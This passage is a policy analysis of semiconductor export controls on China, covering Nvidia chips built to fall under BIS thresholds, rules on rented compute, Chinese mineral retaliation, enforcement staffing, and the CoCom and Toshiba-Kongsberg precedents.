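On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or read its data. The US government had lifted its own ban on the H20 only that month. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), gave no technical evidence. It noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

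Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors for remote control (Fortune, 2025). Its longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was also aimed at Americans who wanted such controls. Nvidia argued that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers and would destroy trust in American technology. It distinguished this from a phone's remote-wipe function, which is optional and controlled by the owner.

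Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government proposed in 1993 and planned to hold spare keys for. This example supports only part of Nvidia's case. The best-known flaw in Clipper, which the computer scientist Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. It made the safeguard useless but didn't expose users to hackers. Clipper is better evidence about trust, because few people wanted a device that the government held a key to. Nvidia's argument is also strongest against secret controls. Experts could openly examine a location check that owners know about, though it could still contain a flaw.

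A buyer can have good reason to avoid a chip that has no flaw. Suppose an American chip is worth $10,000 more to a company than the best alternative, but a remote shutdown would cost the company $200,000. The company should choose the alternative if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 5 percent. A proposal in Congress could raise the company's estimate from 1 percent to 6 percent without anyone altering a chip. A denial from Nvidia would hardly lower that estimate, because Nvidia would deny having a backdoor whether or not one existed, and customers can't easily inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Western governments have reasoned similarly about Huawei, arguing that Chinese law could force it to help with spying.

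The Chinese government then limited purchases. In August 2025, according to press reports, officials urged companies to avoid the H20. In September the same regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Jordamøn writes that in January 2026, the month Washington opened the way for H200 sales, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the chip. The two governments' conditions also clashed, because Washington required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad.

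Beijing later allowed some exceptions. By November 2026 several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments that month and gave no reason.

Fear of backdoors can't fully explain these limits, because Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The security charge gave it a reason to turn companies away from Nvidia. If it had cared only about security, it would probably have kept American chips out of government and military systems without restricting shopping websites. But American proposals to track chips made the charge more believable, so some of the lost sales may be a side effect of those proposals, although Congress had not passed them.

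### Minerals in return for chips

A country can also retaliate by withholding something its rival needs. China refined 91 percent of the world's rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These metals go into the magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. China also produces almost all of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use.

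In December 2024, after the United States widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In April 2025 it put export controls on seven rare earths, and within weeks shortages forced carmakers to stop production at some plants (Jackson, 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*). That October it announced much wider controls, which also covered foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value.

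An assessment of the chip controls should not attribute all of this to them. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* distinguishes the December 2024 ban, which observers widely saw as a response to the chip controls, from the April 2025 measures, which followed President Trump's tariffs. The carmakers' losses should therefore be attributed mainly to the tariffs. The October expansion is harder to attribute. It came ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, but the two countries were still arguing about tariffs.

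Retaliation can also weaken the safeguard that provoked it. In the truce Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to at the end of October 2025, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries and China paused its newest rare-earth controls, each for a year. China also paused its ban on gallium and the other two minerals.

Threats of retaliation are less reliable evidence that a measure harms the side that deploys it. On November 17, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted with its new rule on rented compute, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China extended the pause on the minerals ban, but only until January 27 (The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026)). The short extension lets Beijing make the same threat again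 within weeks.

### Entering side effects in the assessment

For each effect, the assessor should record who bears it, when it arrives, whether anyone can reverse it and how much of it would have happened without the measure. The cases above might give these entries:

| Effect | Who bears it | When | Reversible? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost chip sales | Suppliers' owners and staff | Within weeks | Partly, if the market reopens | Beijing's own purchase limits |
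| New satellite competitors | American manufacturers | Over several years | Partly, but rivals keep their skills | Dot-com crash, European space policy |
| Weak ciphers | Web users everywhere | 15 years or more later | By updates, except for data already stolen | Programming errors, neglected websites |
| Mineral restrictions | Manufacturers that need the minerals | Within weeks | By agreement, though the threat remains | Tariffs |

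The column for other causes can change the total greatly. Suppose suppliers' sales to the target fall by $10 billion a year after a control. If the target's government would have blocked 60 percent of those sales anyway, the control is responsible for $4 billion. If the suppliers can sell half of those goods elsewhere at the same price, they lose $2 billion in revenue, or $1 billion in profit at a 50 percent margin. But if that government blocked the sales only because of the control, the control is responsible for the full $10 billion, and the same calculation gives $2.5 billion in lost profit. When the motive is unclear, as it is with Beijing's limits on Nvidia, the assessor should give both figures.

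Some of these effects should be measured in time, not money. If lost revenue leads a chip designer to cut research, the assessor should estimate how many months this delays its next chip and subtract them from the lead the control preserves. The assessor should also record separately the harm to workers who lose their jobs and to users whose data criminals steal, because it doesn't appear in an exporter's accounts.

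Reversibility matters most when the estimates are poor. A government can try a licensing rule for a year, watch sales and foreign orders, and drop it if the losses are too high. It can't do the same with a weakness in chips that customers will keep using for years, so it should have independent experts look for flaws before the first chip ships.

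## Rules, staff and delays in putting a measure into practice

Licensing rules are fairly easy to reverse, but they take many people to run. Staff have to write the rules, decide on applications, visit buyers and pursue offenders, and adversaries can use the time this takes. Exposure time is the number of months between when a workaround appears and when it is closed. For the AI chip controls, it has ranged from seven months to more than three years.

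### From a decision to a penalty

Officials putting an export control into practice have to define the item, write the rule, license sales, check end users, investigate suspects and punish offenders. Different things go wrong at each step, so each needs its own measure:

| Step | Common causes of delay or error | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Define the item | The threshold tests the wrong property | How useful the best uncontrolled product is, compared with the controlled one |
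| Write the rule | Agencies disagree, or drafters make mistakes | Months from decision to effect, and later corrections |
| License sales | Too few reviewers, vague criteria | Waiting times, and how often a second reviewer disagrees |
| Check end users | Few officers, staged visits | Share of buyers visited, and share of planted violations found |
| Investigate | Leads arrive faster than staff can follow them | Number and age of open cases |
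| Punish | Evidence and suspects are abroad | Months from offence to penalty, and penalty compared with profit |

A single metric can mislead. An agency can shorten its waiting times by approving everything, so the table pairs waiting times with a second opinion. Small staff shortages can also create long backlogs. If investigators receive 500 leads a year and can finish 400, then after three years 300 leads are waiting, and a new one will take nine months to be opened.

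The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often writes rules faster by issuing them as interim final rules, which take effect before it has considered public comments. This shortens exposure time, but mistakes emerge only when companies are already trying to comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), for example, reached BIS on January 17, two months after the October 2023 chip rule took effect. BIS later issued another rule to revise and clarify both the chip rule and its companion rule on chipmaking equipment.

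### Chips that fell just under the threshold

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its processing power was at least 4,800, in the measure BIS later named TPP, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the second threshold because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between chips delay the work. But a chipmaker could avoid the rule by keeping a chip under either threshold.

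Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power as the A100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 Nvidia added the H800, with the H100's TPP of 15,832 and links of 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule set no limit on processing power for chips with slow links, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China became about three times as powerful in under six months.

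In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to catch weaker chips that buyers could combine in large numbers. The exposure time was therefore about 11 months for the A800 and 7 for the H800. According to press reports from August 2023, Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, which would supply as much processing power as 32,000 H100s. The October changes did not affect chips that had already arrived.

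Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, to stay under another of the new thresholds, 2,400. Its exposure time was about 14 months, from early 2024 until the restriction of April 2025. A chip just under the threshold doesn't by itself show that the rule failed. The A800 had all of the A100's processing power, while the H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's. The 2023 thresholds therefore restricted Chinese developers much more than the earlier ones had, at least for training.

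BIS can also tell a company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, as it did for the H20. A letter can close a gap within days, but it binds only the company that receives it, so rivals can keep selling similar products until they get letters too.

### Forty months of rented chips

Chinese companies could also leave the chips abroad and rent them. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review, the rule wasn't explicit about whether this requirement covered selling the chips' computing power as a service. Demand for AI chips then rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

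The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of the most advanced AI models. It formally took effect on January 13, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but the Trump administration dropped it in May, when companies were due to start complying. Some of the dropped provisions would have limited renting to China, according to the National Law Review. BIS published a replacement in November 2026.

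If the count starts in October 2023, the exposure time divides up as follows:

| Period | Months | Why the gap stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to January 2025 | 15 | No rule clearly covered renting |
| January to May 2025 | 4 | Companies had time to prepare |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | 18 | BIS had dropped one rule and not issued another |
| November 2026 to February 2027 | 3 | Data centres with existing customers have 90 days to get a licence |

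Some of these months matter more than others. If rented compute doubled every year, customers would use nearly four-fifths of the total in the last 21 months. An assessor should therefore weight each month by the compute that got through in it, if there is an estimate.

Disagreement inside the government may explain part of the 18-month gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies were split on whether to issue the rule. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

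Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule also made an older requirement uncertain. The rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). About a year later, BIS guidance confirmed that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

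BIS now says that the phrase "for an entity" has covered some renting since 2023. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the agency applies it to cases where a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the remote user of more than half of a data centre's computing power. If BIS is right, then for many of the 40 months it failed to enforce a rule that already covered some of this renting. The agency wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves, although it had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. Companies may therefore trust its favourable advice less in future.

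### The 12 million TPP rule

The November 2026 rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", if the supplier has "knowledge" that the site will give such a company access to a "significant volume of computing power". The rule sets that volume at more than 12 million TPP.

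Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP gives 758 chips, close to the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, 758 chips would draw roughly a megawatt. Under the assumptions used earlier for secret data centres, they would take more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, so a customer who stays under the threshold can't train the largest models in a useful time.

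Customers can't avoid the threshold by spreading one training run over several sites, because the rule adds up "linked data centers" that pool their computing. They can still run a finished model across unconnected sites, since each user's request can go to a different one. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and serve its users from all of them. The threshold therefore seems likely to limit training more than everyday use. Its effect also depends on how operators count compute. Katten advises them to add it up for each group of related customers. If that is correct, one site could serve 20 unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each and need no licence.

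Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in the export rules includes being aware that something is highly probable. Under that standard alone, suppliers would benefit from not asking questions. A note in the new rule therefore requires a supplier to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

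The rule also covers the immediate customer's own clients. Suppose a Singaporean company rents 5,000 H100s in Norway and trains a model for a company in Shanghai. The supplier needs a licence if it has reason to know this. If the Singaporean company takes on the work after the chips arrive, the data centre's owner or operator has to get the licence. This will be harder to enforce, because the operator may have no business in the United States. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming a wider power than before, over a service that foreigners provide to other foreigners. If a court rejected that claim, part of the gap would reopen.

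Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of the data centre's customers, because of what the rule calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Holland & Knight's summary adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports to BIS monthly. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), each report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Officials could use these reports as a register for random inspections.

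Data centres that already supplied more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies have until about February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The 90-day delay means honest operators don't have to cut off customers overnight, but it also lets those customers plan to finish work before the deadline. A company renting 100,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule doesn't specify which existing arrangements qualify for the delay.

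When the licence requirement does apply, the operator can switch off the customer's access to rented compute, an advantage the controlling government does not have with chips that have already reached China. The customer will still have any model it has trained and copied.

### Eleven officers

BIS posts export control officers abroad to visit buyers and check whether goods are where they should be. It had 11 such officers, according to figures from a congressional hearing in February 2026. If each made two visits a week for 46 weeks, they would make about 1,000 visits a year, covering chips, machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else the agency controls.

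The 879,868 chips that BIS approved for Chinese companies in six months would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers, or 10,000 for each officer. The officers' workload depends more on the number of sites than on the number of servers, however. With 1,000 visits a year, they could easily cover 100 large data centres, but they could reach only a tenth of 10,000 small buyers, even if they checked nothing else. Random sampling would reduce the work. Visiting the 300 chips in the earlier sampling example would take less than a third of the officers' year, even if every chip were at a different site.

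BIS had about $191 million for all its work in fiscal 2025. Congress raised this to about $235 million for 2026, and the administration asked for $450 million for 2027. BIS cannot hire with the requested money until Congress appropriates it, and under a stopgap budget agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate. If recruitment, security clearance and training then take 18 months, which is longer than the A800 was on the market, an officer funded in October 2026 would start work in April 2028.

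The November 2026 rule compensates for the shortage of officers partly by requiring suppliers to check data centres and data centres to check their customers. These companies know the buyers better than BIS does and far outnumber its officers. But they earn money from each sale, so they have a reason to accept weak answers. BIS would have to audit some of the checks, and could measure how good they are by comparing the companies' conclusions with its own for a random sample of customers.

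### Pauses and reversals

For years a company on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Entity List could often avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. The Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, closed that route by covering any company at least half owned by listed ones. After the rule had applied for about six weeks, BIS suspended it for a year as part of the truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. China likewise extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

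The suspension reopened a workaround that BIS had already closed, so its 14 months count as exposure time. Washington agreed to the suspension as part of a deal in which China made concessions on minerals, and an assessor should weigh the exposure against those concessions.

Exporters can't ignore the suspended rule. BIS can bring it back without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), which advises companies to update their ownership checks now. Companies that follow this advice pay much of the cost of complying while the rule isn't blocking any exports. Others may wait, especially if they remember the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies that spent the spring of 2025 preparing for that rule's May deadline wasted much of the money, and waiting would have cost them nothing.

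The targets can also use a pause to prepare. Suppose a subsidiary needs $10 million of parts next year. Buying them early would add $1 million in storage and interest, while buying them on the black market after the rule returned would add $7.5 million. The subsidiary should buy early if it thinks the rule has more than a 13 percent chance of returning. It could also use the pause to sell enough shares to bring the listed owner's stake below 50 percent.

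Reversals in the other direction have similar effects. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A Chinese company that expects the US to tighten the policy again has reason to buy as many chips as it can now. Uncertainty also makes workarounds somewhat harder. A developer planning a Malaysian data centre for Chinese tenants may struggle to get a ten-year loan if lenders think a new rule could force the tenants out within two years.

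### Broad rules or exact ones

Officials who want to stop workarounds tend to favour broad, simple rules, because a buyer can't easily redesign a purchase to escape a rule that covers nearly everything. Exporters usually prefer exact rules that leave harmless trade alone. Which kind of rule works better depends on how many staff the agency has and how quickly each side adapts.

Suppose exporters make 20,000 sales a year, of which 200 are dangerous, and an agency has 10,000 hours a year to review them. A broad rule covers every sale. Reviewers have half an hour for each and spot 40 percent of the dangerous ones, so they stop 80. An exact rule covers 2,000 sales, including 120 of the dangerous ones. Reviewers now have five hours for each sale and spot 90 percent, so they stop 108. (All of these figures are invented.)

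The exact rule does better until buyers respond. If they redesign 80 of the 120 dangerous purchases to fall outside it, reviewers stop only 36 a year until the agency revises the rule. Let *m* be the months buyers take to adapt and *e* the exposure time, in months, until the agency revises the rule. The exact rule then stops an average of (108*m* + 36*e*) ÷ (*m* + *e*) dangerous sales a year. This beats the broad rule's 80 only if *e* is less than about two-thirds of *m*. With the A800, Nvidia took about one month to respond and BIS took about 11. At those speeds, the exact rule would stop 42 dangerous sales a year, about half as many as the broad rule.

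The broad rule also delays 19,800 harmless sales, compared with 1,880 under the exact rule. If each delay costs $20,000, the broad rule costs about $358 million more a year, or over $9 million for each extra dangerous sale it stops. That might be worth paying to stop a shipment of 10,000 chips, but not to stop the sale of a single server.

The AI Diffusion Rule was the broadest of the chip controls, but no exporter ever had to follow it. Its reach probably made it harder to defend, because it required licences for buyers in countries that posed little risk. Exact rules can also be burdensome. The November 2026 rule came with what the National Law Review calls a 132-page manual, and Holland & Knight expects a "significant new compliance burden" for chip designers, factories, cloud companies and others.

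Some of that burden falls on companies that nobody suspects. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips that foreign factories make for outside designers, partly to stop Chinese companies from having their designs made abroad. Holland & Knight notes that designers with headquarters in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under the rule, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) also identifies doubts about "bare-metal" rental to Chinese customers, in which one customer has a whole server to itself.

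An agency can combine the two approaches by writing a broad rule and exempting trade it considers safe, but each exemption can become a workaround. The November 2026 rule exempts computing that customers use exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people. Katten points out that the preamble contradicts this by giving operators who serve such systems only 90 days before they need a licence. Even if BIS settles the wording, a video company could rent 20,000 chips for recommendations and train a chatbot on them at night. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is and how it checked them, but it may have no way to see what the chips are running.

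## Getting allies and other suppliers to take part

An agency with good rules and enough staff can still fail to keep a product from an adversary if companies in other countries sell the same thing. The agency then depends on those countries' governments to restrict their own exporters, and those governments may see little reason to do so.

### When a control binds

A control binds, meaning that it limits what the target gets, only while spare supply from countries outside the control, plus leakage, stays below the target's demand. (Demand here means what the target wants beyond its own production.)

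Suppose a target needs 40 units of a good a year, and a supplier outside the control can provide 10 units a year now and adds 15 units of annual capacity each year. Without smuggling, the target is 30 units short at first and 15 short a year later. After two years the outside supplier can meet the whole demand, and the control no longer limits the target's supply. If smugglers bring in another 5 units a year, this happens after 20 months, so ending the smuggling would extend the control's effect by only four months. Persuading the outside supplier not to expand would keep the target 25 units short every year, even with the smuggling.

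Officials call this outside supply "foreign availability." American regulators test for it by asking whether the target can get an item of comparable quality from a non-American source, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The answer can change quickly. In the example, officials would keep the control after a test at the start, but would have grounds to drop it two years later. They should also ask how fast the outside supplier could grow, especially since the control sends it new customers.

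Foreign availability can be hard to prove. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, asked to sell the Soviet Union ten presses for shaping metal. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, recounts that the US government refused at first, then changed its mind because France had already sold the Soviets such presses. But the sale also needed approval from CoCom, the Western export control committee, which refused because France never admitted to its own sales, and the company lost the order.

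A coalition's share of the world market can overstate its power. Suppose its members make 960 of the 1,000 units the world buys each year. Outside suppliers make only 40, but if the target needs no more than that, they could sell all 40 to the target and leave their old customers to buy from the members. The members would then deny the target nothing, despite their 96 percent market share. Market share can also understate a coalition's power if outside suppliers can't make the good without a part that only members produce.

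### CoCom's gentlemen's agreement

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members: the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia. It had no founding treaty. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it stayed informal out of deference to governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Wrubel describes a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

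CoCom members agreed on secret lists of nuclear, military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). A government needed the consent of every other member to sell a sensitive listed item to the Soviet bloc. Any member could therefore veto a sale, but only if the selling government chose to report it. CoCom could not punish anyone, and each government policed its own companies. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland did not join, and Soviet buyers got listed goods through all three.

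The members also had different amounts of trade to lose. In the early 1980s, trade with the Soviet bloc made up 1.7 percent of American exports, but 2 to 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries. The United States wanted longer lists and stricter enforcement, while its allies tended to put trade first.

Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo. They give three reasons why American officials later pushed for a wider one. First, Soviet civilian and military industry used much of the same technology, so officials moved from controlling products to controlling the know-how behind them. A 1976 Pentagon study, the Bucy Report, even recommended restricting ordinary commercial computers because they would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Second, American presidents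 also used controls to punish Soviet behaviour, such as the trial of a dissident or the invasion of Afghanistan. Third, members of Congress publicised sales that had helped the Soviet army, which made officials reluctant to take anything off a list. In the 1980s the Defense Department was still defending controls on personal computers sold in ordinary shops.

The allies adopted only some of the American controls. In the late 1980s the American list had 214 categories, and only 124 of them were also on CoCom's. Controls on the other 90 could work only if no other country made a comparable product. Members also asked for exceptions to the common list, and in the 1970s these reached thousands a year. The United States asked for exceptions too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped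 them improve their missile guidance.

The worst dispute concerned a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions and extended them to foreign companies that used American technology. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally of Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts, and Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982.

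### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1980. An American spy ring led by John Walker, a former navy man, had told the Soviets that the US Navy could track their submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation then looked in the West for machines that could cut quieter propellers. It reached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading company. Toshiba Machine had refused such requests before, but changed its mind when it learned that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

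Under contracts signed in 1981, Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The machines could control nine axes of movement at once, while CoCom allowed no more than two. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them and software for designing propellers. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, each with five axes, for $10.7 million.

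The companies lied to get their licences, describing the first machines as two-axis models for a civilian plant in Leningrad and the later ones as drilling machines. All eight went to Leningrad, the first four to a shipyard. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check their purchases, but no Japanese licensing official questioned the application. Norway had only six people to oversee its whole licensing system.

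Accounts of the discovery differ. In one, the trading company's Moscow manager tried to blackmail his employer and Toshiba Machine, then wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when neither paid. In another, Pentagon officials pieced the story together from several clues, including quieter submarines. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account by an analyst who worked on the case, dates the first intelligence to early or mid-1986.

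Detection did not bring a quick response. Japan rejected an American complaint in 1986 and another that December from Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official who had asked 25 years earlier what should come after detection. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, but Japan started one only after the story reached the American press in April. By then the first machines had been running for more than three years.

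Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. Japan also lengthened prison terms for offenders and planned to increase its licensing inspectors from 34 to 80. A Tokyo court convicted the company and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading arm and proposed extending its own time limit from two years to ten.

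Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products from the American market, where it earned $2.5 billion a year. But American companies needed Toshiba's parts. Tektronix, an Oregon electronics company, told Congress it could not get enough memory chips without Toshiba. After months of lobbying, Congress cut the penalty to about $200 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*. Congress barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years, but barred its parent company only from government contracts. Japan's trade minister still called the sanctions "deplorable", because Japan had already punished the company (Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*).

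### The $30 billion estimate

Claims about the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The best-known figure, about $30 billion, came from at least two different calculations. Wrubel cites a Pentagon official who put the cost of new anti-submarine development at $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years. A congressman told Japan's trade minister that the navy would need 30 more submarines at $1 billion each (Los Angeles Times (1987)). The similar totals don't confirm each other because the first is for research and the second is for ships. The Americans also had a reason to choose a high number, since they were seeking damages from Japan and Norway, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) reports.

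Both calculations count the full cost of regaining the American lead as damage from the sale. But Soviet submarines were becoming quieter anyway, according to experts in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. One of them, the naval analyst Norman Polmar, thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected the newest Soviet classes, because the timing did not fit. But he expected the machines to cause trouble later by letting the Soviets make good propellers faster and more cheaply. The CIA analyst also says that many people in the Defense Department leaked the findings to argue for more spending on submarines.

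The estimate could be much lower if it accounts for what the Soviets would have achieved without the sale. The same Pentagon official thought the sale had saved them seven to ten years in propeller development. If so, the United States would have needed the new defences eventually, and the sale only made it pay sooner. Spending $30 billion seven to ten years early costs about $9 billion to $12 billion at 5 percent interest. If the sale saved the Soviets only two years, the cost is under $3 billion. These figures leave out the danger to American ships in the meantime, which nobody can price. Even so, the lowest claim of $1 billion is more than 35 times the $28 million that Toshiba Machine received for the eight machines, so one company's decision to sell can cost a coalition far more than the company earns.

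### How far CoCom's lessons apply to China

Lind and Mastanduno (Texas National Security Review, 2025) draw three lessons from CoCom. Control lists grow until enforcement weakens and partners defect, the target gets much of the technology anyway, and allies quarrel over the controls. They expect all three problems to be worse with China.

American export control lists have grown. In December 2024, for example, the United States added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. Lists can also shrink, as Washington's decision to allow H200 sales shows. Some of the growth since 2022 has closed workarounds such as Nvidia's A800 chip. An assessor should therefore ask whether an addition blocks another route to an item that was already restricted or restricts something new. Restricting something new is more likely to reduce allied support.

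The lesson about access is harder to apply. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through Soviet intelligence services. The figure leaves out technology the Soviets wanted but failed to get. A Soviet engineer could learn a lot from one stolen machine, but a large chip factory needs many lithography machines, some as big as a bus, so it is much harder to supply by smuggling. But Chinese companies make better use of what they get than Soviet ones did.

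The lesson about allies probably carries over best. The Soviet Union threatened nearly every member of CoCom directly, and trade with its bloc never exceeded a tenth of the members' total. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. Japan has a territorial dispute with China, but the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat. The chairman of SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

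No body like CoCom coordinates controls on China. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and leaves every licensing decision to individual governments. Two American specialists, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, have proposed a new organisation called "CoCom's daughter". Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because countries such as South Korea might refuse to choose sides so openly, but they also blame the lack of an organisation for delays that let Chinese companies stockpile. Governments could avoid some of that delay without a new organisation by announcing their controls on the same day.

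One advantage of today's controls is that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so for that item Washington needed to persuade just one foreign government. No outside supplier can replace ASML until China or somebody else learns to build the machines.

### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. Under American pressure it let the licence lapse in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. But ASML had already sold many older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to Chinese factories before the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Japan, whose companies also make lithography machines and many other chipmaking tools, began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same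 for advanced DUV machines in September. Chinese buyers therefore had nine months to stock up on Japanese tools and almost eleven for Dutch ones.

Dutch and Japanese officials present their controls differently than American officials do. Japan avoids naming China, and European governments resist singling out one country. When Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for DUV machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved.

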